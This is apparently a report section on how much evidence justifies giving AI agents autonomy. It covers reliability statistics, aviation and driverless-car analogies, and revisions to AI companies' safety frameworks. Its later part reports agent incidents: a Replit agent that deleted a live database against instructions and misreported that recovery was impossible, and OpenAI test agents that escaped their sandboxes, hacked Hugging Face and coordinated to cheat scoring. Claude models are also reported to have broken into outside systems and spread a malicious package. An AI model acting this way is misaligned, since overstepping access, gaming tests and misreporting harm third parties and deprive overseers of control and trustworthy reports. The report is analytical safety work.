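Replacing the model changes the conditions, so the old model's sessions are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are alike. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for a similar problem. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer whose last eight models all proved safe, the chance that the ninth will be safe is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini think such estimates are probably optimistic, since a new product is likely to differ from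 the old ones in some important way.

New permissions change the conditions too. An agent that could only edit files could not have emailed a customer list to a stranger, so a million sessions without incident did not test whether it would. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. In 1993 they knew of no way to use a program's test results in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

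Sessions also aren't fully independent. If 50 companies each have an agent run the same nightly job 200 times, that makes 10,000 sessions, but a job that works on Monday will probably work on Tuesday. The record may provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials, which would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 6%. A fault that all customers share can also stay hidden for months and then affect them all on the same day. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A fault in a recent software update let one switch's recovery disrupt its neighbours, and the outage lasted about nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed over 180 years.

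Unnoticed failures make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If users notice only one failure in 20, then 10,000 sessions without a reported failure provide only as much evidence as 500 properly checked ones. The highest plausible failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 1,000, which would mean 6,000 failures a day at a million sessions a day. An agent's record could therefore be good evidence about deletions, which users tend to notice, but poor evidence about leaks.

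An attacker who adapts can break all these assumptions at once. In Trajectory Labs' test, no attack on Claude in auto mode succeeded. If we treat the 2,160 attempts as independent, the success rate for such attacks is probably below 0.14%. But the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, and if we count scenarios instead, the limit is about 4%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who can keep inventing scenarios until one works, and Rehberger soon claimed to have found one that did. Against such an attacker, the failure rate can be near zero until somebody finds a weakness and very high the next day, so a clean record gives little warning.

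A clean record is most persuasive when the model hasn't changed, the work is familiar, the permissions are the same, nobody is trying to fool the model, and its mistakes are obvious. Many programmers work under roughly these conditions for weeks at a time. They have good reason to relax about an agent breaking their own code, but its record there gives them little reason to connect the agent to their email.

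### Why very safe systems are hard to prove safe

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about computers whose failure could kill people. Airliners, for example, had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for some time without failure should give it only even odds of running that long again without failure. To give it even odds of running a billion hours without failure, that person would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, which would take a single aircraft about 114,000 years.

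Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a million copies of a program ran continuously, each of those faults would appear about 200 times a year. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

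Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly. But fatal crashes do happen, and estimating their rate precisely takes far more driving than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliable the cars were in terms of deaths and injuries. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles by then, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

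Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes less driving. A colleague of Thomas had read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) responded that the cars must also face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers, since a million easy miles would not show that a car can cope with snow.

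*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that RAND's calculation leaves out the precautions a company takes before its cars reach the road. The post suggests it would be better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't help a company that lacks good evidence from elsewhere. The post says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it. Littlewood and Strigini found the same for software. Someone who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it before the testing.

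They suggested designing systems that don't depend on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. Any further reduction in risk had to come from other protections. For an agent, these could be backups it cannot delete or passwords it never receives.

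Adding a second program as a check helps too, but usually less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 sessions and its checker misses one harmful action in 1,000. If their errors were independent, harm would get through once in a million sessions. Experiments with programs written by separate teams found less benefit than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for another. An agent and a classifier that are both language models may well fail on the same inputs too.

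### When people see a near miss

A clean record may hide near misses, in which only luck prevented a disaster. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

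In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. If people don't know how dangerous something is, it could be sensible for them to lower that estimate a little each time it ends well, but this may not explain why they felt safer.

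The same pattern appeared with natural disasters. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took less care to protect themselves after a near miss with flooding or a hurricane, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

Dillon later found that the effect depends on how people understand the near miss. In *Close encounters*, she distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as a disaster avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. People take more risks after the first kind and more precautions after the second. She also describes an earlier study of real evacuations that found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which missed them, but this had little influence on whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran weeks later.

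People can interpret an agent's mistake in two ways when it causes no damage. When auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across Anthropic's computing cluster, one customer may have seen this as proof that the safeguard works, and another as a warning about what Claude will attempt without it. Both are right, but the first interpretation is more likely to encourage someone to give Claude more permissions.

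Developers can also use near misses to estimate the rate of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that in 10,000 sessions an agent never caused lasting damage, but 50 times it deleted the wrong files and the user restored them from a backup. If backups fail one time in 100, the agent will cause permanent loss about once in 20,000 sessions, or about 50 times a day at a million sessions a day. With the rule of three, the developer could conclude only that the daily number was probably below 300. Aviation regulators used the near-miss method to relax one of their best-known safety rules.

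### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. On ocean routes, twins had to take long detours or airlines had to use aircraft with three or four engines. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines regulators had written the rule for, and manufacturers and airlines wanted the cheaper twins to fly farther from airports. In 1980 the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reportedly told Boeing that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed it.

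The FAA allowed it in 1985, under a scheme called ETOPS, and later extended the limit. For each extension, it set a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The last column of the table gives a simplified estimate of the chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight, assuming that engines fail independently and that, after one fails, the other must run for the whole permitted time.

| Year | Permitted flying time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
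|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 2007 | More than 180 minutes (330 in this calculation) | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

The estimated risk fell at every step because the required reliability rose faster than the distance. The second column alone looks like drift, since the limit grew in steps under constant commercial pressure. The FAA had in effect put numbers on the WebGPT paper's principle that the burden of proof should rise with the stakes.

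The FAA could also measure what it asked for, which was a low rate of single-engine shutdowns. No airline could fly enough to show directly that it would lose both engines only once in 52 million flights, but single shutdowns are common enough to count. They are also usually harmless, and they are hard to hide because the crew has to fly to an airport on the other engine. By the rule of three, 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown are enough to show a rate below 0.02 per 1,000 hours. The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 hours of experience.

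The FAA made an exception to this reliance on experience in 1995, when it approved the new Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before the aircraft had carried any paying passengers. It based the approval on an unusually demanding test programme. European regulators started the 777 at 120 minutes and wanted a year of trouble-free service before allowing 180. The aircraft's later record supports the FAA's judgement, but the European approach relied less on the tests being complete.

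The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that engines fail independently. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board lost both engines over the Atlantic because it ran out of fuel. Mechanics had fitted a mismatched part that damaged a fuel line, and the crew unknowingly fed fuel from the good side into the leak. The pilots glided to the Azores and everyone survived. Counting engine shutdowns could not have predicted this. ETOPS therefore also restricts who may work on both engines at once, so that one mechanic is less likely to make the same mistake on both.

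### Cars without safety drivers

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, removed people from the driver's seat with less evidence than aviation regulators had. It began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless ride service to the public there in October 2020. That month it published data from 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers and 65,000 miles without them.

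When a safety driver takes over, no one sees what the car would have done alone, so Waymo simulated it. The company reported 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. Developers of agents could similarly take commands that users had refused, run them in a copy of the user's system and record any damage. This would give them evidence about how an agent behaves without approval before they stop requiring it.

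Six million miles was too little driving to show that Waymo's cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company relied on minor crashes, simulations and test tracks, then gathered better evidence once the cars were carrying passengers. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The plausible range was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. The company's data through September 2025 covered 127 million miles and showed a reduction of about 90%. That is strong evidence on serious injuries, but 127 million miles is less than half the distance needed, under the rule of three, to settle whether the cars kill fewer people.

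Critics have several reasonable objections. Waymo's own staff did much of the analysis and chose how to adjust for crashes that human drivers never report. The company kept changing its software, so the total combines results from many versions. Most of the miles were on city streets in mild weather. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, so software can beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver.

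Waymo has partly answered the last objection. In 2022 it published simulations based on real fatal crashes, comparing its system with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The test was small and Waymo built both the system and the driver model, but it did compare its product with a careful human, which Anthropic did not do in August.

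Average crash rates can also miss particular weaknesses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Nobody was injured, so these violations barely affected its injury figures. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stalled at dark traffic lights at the same time. Human drivers also handle dark traffic lights badly, but they don't all make the same mistake at once.

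### How agents compare

Agents have a large advantage over aircraft and cars in the number of trials. At a million sessions a day, a developer would collect 10,000 sessions in a quarter of an hour and a billion in under three years. Agents also produce many near misses, such as commands that the classifier blocks or changes that users undo, which a developer could count the way the FAA counts engine shutdowns.

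But developers usually replace a model long before it could complete a billion sessions, while an engine type can stay in service for decades. An engine's manufacturer also has to show that a change is safe before airlines fly with it. Agents work in far more varied conditions than engines do. One user's agent edits a hobby website while another's manages a company's servers, and the record of one is little evidence of how safe the other is.

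These fields also differ in how failures are reported. Airlines must report engine shutdowns to the FAA, and since 2021 American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so outsiders can check at least part of Waymo's claims. When an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, the user may complain online, tell the developer or do nothing. Anthropic has published more about such failures than most companies, but it decides what to count and when to publish.

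The ETOPS rules also stated the required shutdown rate before an airline applied. A developer could likewise announce that its agent will stop asking for approval of some type of command only when it does serious damage in fewer than one session in 100,000, and will start asking again if the rate rises above that. To show that the rate is this low, the developer would need 300,000 sessions without serious damage, which is less than eight hours of use at a million sessions a day.

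Checking the sessions would be the slow part. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no serious damage, they have shown only that the rate of serious damage is below about 1 in 1,000, even if the developer has another 50 million unexamined sessions. Automated review can cover far more, but the developer would first have to plant known failures among the sessions to learn how many the automated reviewer misses. If it finds half of the planted failures, the developer needs to review twice as many sessions to support the same claim.

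## Have companies and governments loosened their written rules?

AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance the safeguards a company must have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. These frameworks cover decisions such as whether to train a model, let staff use it or release it, but not details like permission prompts. Both companies have since loosened some of their rules and tightened others.

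### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarized the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level.

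The first version of the promise, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added a less extreme exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

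Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, went much further. It separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations include making a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out irreversible sabotage and securing the most advanced models against theft by very capable states. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

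Anthropic justified the change by pointing to competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. It will delay if it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if three companies are close to building such a model and two are careful but the third is careless. Yet a close race with a careless company is probably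 when a delay would be hardest and most needed. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, but Anthropic does not promise to do so.

Supporters of the change argued that the old policy had falsely implied that Anthropic was bound to stop regardless of what its competitors did, and that some of its requirements distorted safety work. Critics replied that the text had been clear and that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional from the start. The critics are mostly right about the wording. Even the 2024 exception applied only once a competitor had gone ahead or was about to, whereas the 2026 version removed the promise before that had happened.

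However, GovAI also points out that Anthropic didn't weaken any of its existing safeguards. It added Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals. It also kept its written standard for what safety would require, but as a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone.

### Replication and automated research

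Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources without help was a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard", its third level of safeguards. The change may reflect what Anthropic had learned, but the changelog doesn't cite an experiment or any other new evidence for it.

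The same revision replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far from dangerous, and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished its latest evaluations three days late and sometimes fell short of its own rules on method. It argues that a longer interval avoids rushed tests. That is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the breaches, but a company whose standards were drifting would also relax a rule after missing it.

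In 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which could lead to advances too fast for anyone to evaluate. In March 2025, it split this into a lower threshold for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

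If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, just as Anthropic was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed it, version 3.0 removed that threshold and left only one for dramatic acceleration or full automation. Much of the work required under the lower threshold remained, because Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, and version 3.0 made that risk a separate category.

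The new threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would be

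9 × 9 = 81,

or an 81-fold gain. Researchers could work twice as fast and still fall well short of this, for instance because they all need the same chips for their experiments.

In July Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement. That makes sense, but in both clarifications Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet.

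### Anthropic declares its threshold met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing to the American securities regulator that it had met this threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just below the threshold of 2. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July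 models had not crossed it. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreted the same work as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's last change to the definition took effect on 8 July, a week before the date METR assessed. Redefining a threshold when you are close to it looks bad, but the change didn't stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met four months later. It based that declaration on a forecast instead of waiting for measurements that lag behind the research. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details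 could help others go faster.

Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold without the necessary safeguards. Under version 3.4, reaching this threshold commits it to plans that include ambitious security research, thorough logs of its AI development that other AI systems search for problems, and a Risk Report that an outside expert reviews. Some of this work had already started. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months early, the company had built an automated way to attack its biological weapons safeguards that met its goal of matching outside testers. By 19 November Anthropic had announced that it was activating part of the policy, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

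At the end of November, Anthropic went beyond what its policy required. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei proposed that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but thought even a short wait would stop a new model from immediately helping to build the next. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January to improve its safeguards.

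The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He imagined six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days if each wait were the length Amodei wants in law. The wait is also an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without revising its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise these steps over time.

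### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first framework graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk, including autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. A model that could survive and copy itself with almost no human help would have scored critical.

The second version, in April 2025, split up the autonomy category. AI self-improvement kept its thresholds and required safeguards. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics that had neither. It said it wanted binding rules only for risks that met certain criteria, such as being severe and measurable, and that these two risks did not yet meet them. Anthropic had made a similar decision about replication six months earlier. The two companies may have looked at the same evidence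 and agreed, or Anthropic's decision may have made OpenAI's easier.

OpenAI also added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

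The reasoning behind this clause is stronger for weapons than for autonomy. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide it. But if an agent escapes from OpenAI's own computers, it adds to whatever damage other companies' agents do, so a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason to relax rules on autonomy.

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules. In September it proposed that a safety case should come before each frontier training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The agents in the July attack were still under evaluation, as Barkett and colleagues note, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The proposal is close to the view of Nakano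 and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that the burden of proof should rise "even at train time". How strict the proposal is in practice will depend on who judges the safety case and whether a weak one can stop the training.

### Do the revisions follow evidence or competition?

Barkett and colleagues' timing test treats revisions as a sign of learning if they follow new safety information and of normalization if they follow competitive events. They also expect normalization to loosen procedures and entrench clauses about competitors, while learning should lead companies to qualify or strengthen their thresholds.

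| Revision | Direction | Stated reason | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Looser on replication and testing; new threshold for AI research | The old threshold was too low and fixed tests went out of date | Anthropic had missed some of its own testing rules; it released computer use a week later |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Mixed: more detailed thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out five weeks earlier |
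| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Looser on replication; new clause on competitors | Binding rules should cover severe, measurable risks | OpenAI released its o3 model the next day |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Looser: security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the relevant risks | Claude Opus 4 came out eight days later |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Looser on pausing; stricter on reporting | Pausing alone could leave careless developers in front | Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out its AI research threshold |
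| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Slightly looser: harder reading of the research threshold | The wording was ambiguous | Readers had asked for clarification |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Stricter: the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand outside reviews | None in the changelog | Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Looser on the research threshold and on staff access to full reports; stricter on disclosing redactions | The threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive | AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
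| OpenAI proposal, September 2026 | Stricter, if adopted | Safety arguments should come before training | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Stricter, but an experiment | To slow self-improvement | Anthropic had declared its threshold met and gone public |

Some of the history fits normalization. In 2023, a competitor's behaviour mattered only in an emergency, but by 2026 it was central to whether Anthropic would promise to delay. Three of the revisions that loosened the rules came eight days or less before an important release. But the two most recent changes tightened the rules, and both came soon after new safety information. OpenAI had learned that its agents could break out during an evaluation, and Anthropic had learned that AI was speeding up its research.

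The test can't show much more, partly because releases are so frequent. Suppose that OpenAI or Anthropic releases an important model about once a month, at random times. A revision on a random date would have a 60% chance of falling within two weeks of a release. Eight of ten revisions would do so by chance about one time in six, so that result wouldn't prove that competition drives revisions. Researchers would need many more revisions, from more companies, and a list of relevant events drawn up before they looked at the dates.

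Deciding what counts as learning is also difficult. Barkett and colleagues predict that companies that are learning will qualify their thresholds. Anthropic's July revision did qualify a threshold, but it made the threshold harder to meet as well. It would be safer to ask separately whether a revision rests on new evidence and whether it allows more risk.

In version 3.0, Anthropic made a strategic choice to loosen its own promise to pause, openly and because of what its competitors might do. This fits neither explanation neatly. It wasn't justified updating, because Anthropic made the change without new evidence of safety. In Vaughan's account, people come to see a danger as normal because nothing has gone wrong, but Anthropic didn't argue that pausing had become unnecessary because its models had proved safe, and it still thought the industry as a whole should meet strict standards. Whether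 the choice was a good one depends mostly on whether a pause by Anthropic would have slowed anyone else down.

### Europe's law on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, so the EU's legislators anticipated the problem that Anthropic's testers showed.

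Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems that suits their risks, level of autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Most uses of coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act, so a programmer who runs one in bypass mode on a hobby project isn't breaking this rule. Article 14 would apply if she used the same model to rank job applicants.

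These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main official reason was that the technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready, and businesses had also lobbied for more time. Neither reason is evidence that high-risk systems need less oversight, and giving companies time to find out how to comply doesn't mean that legislators now think oversight matters less.

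The rule on oversight therefore still stands in principle, but it will take effect late. The European Commission first proposed it in April 2021, before OpenAI published WebGPT, and the first duties will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal. The latest delay, of 16 months, is over three times as long as auto mode took to go from a research preview to a default.

Some effects of the delay could also be permanent. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their developers later change the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring agent in mid-2027 might not have to meet Article 14 for years. The exemption matters less if companies keep redesigning their agents, as most do now, but it gives them a reason to describe significant changes as minor.

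California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. Companies may still loosen their frameworks, as long as they do so publicly. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### Official advice on agents

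Governments had published little specifically about agents before 2026, so they had hardly any official advice to loosen. In January 2026 Singapore issued a governance framework that recommends limiting in advance what an agent can access and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias. That spring, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and allied countries advised organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access.

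Many people are less cautious than this advice recommends. In June, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Many of those sessions were probably low-risk programming, so the users weren't necessarily ignoring the official view of what is dangerous. But the advice is voluntary, and it came after many users had already formed their habits.

Anthropic's rules for customers are binding and in some respects stricter. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the company's new usage policy, in effect from November, requires a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk areas such as health, law and finance. Customers who let Claude control hardware need a qualified person who can watch what it does and stop it. At about the same time, Anthropic was making auto mode the default on its remaining Claude Code plans.

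## Did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 reverse the trend?

In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live data, exposed passwords and broke into other organisations' computers. If people had been setting agents' autonomy according to the evidence, these incidents should have led them to withdraw some of it. Developers did withdraw some permissions, mainly where they train and test models, but customers' agents mostly kept gaining autonomy.

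### Accidents in ordinary use

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him he couldn't recover the data, but he restored it.

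The agent had direct access to the live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate each project's live database from the one used for development, and promised easier recovery and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Two months later, Replit released a version that it said could work by itself for 200 minutes. Replit had limited what the agent could access while letting it work longer alone, which is a reasonable response if the separation keeps the agent away from live data.

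In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their costs went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, that Kiro asks for approval by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

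Amazon blamed the agent's overly broad permissions rather than its autonomy, and it may well have been right. But such permissions do more harm when they are given to an agent that would delete the whole environment than to an engineer who would never think of doing so. Amazon's fix took this into account by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, so at Amazon the incident led to more human approval.

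Other accidents are much less visible. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that an engineer asked to check proposed changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a file for one access token, but the file also contained passwords for the company's live systems. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. NordLayer, the security company that reported this, sells products to prevent such leaks, so it has an interest in publicising them.

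### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without internet access, but they got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services, which it doesn't name. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

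The agents were trying to get a better score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining their behaviour on behalf of METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. OpenAI's scoring software didn't make the check they were trying to get past, so the effort was pointless.

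Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and stopped. Others had doubts but carried on when another agent told them to.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. By 4 July, the agents' activity had crashed a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. The leaders who dealt with the crash hadn't understood what the internal team had seen in May.

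Barkett and colleagues suggested that safety information might fail to reach decision-makers at AI companies. OpenAI has now documented a case in which this happened without anyone hiding information. The July restart was also premature. Staff had repaired the service without finding out why agents kept trying to leave their sandboxes, and the repair worked only until the agents found another way out.

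### Break-ins by Claude

Anthropic began to review its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. In all four incidents, an outside partner had built the test and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

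Anthropic described what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
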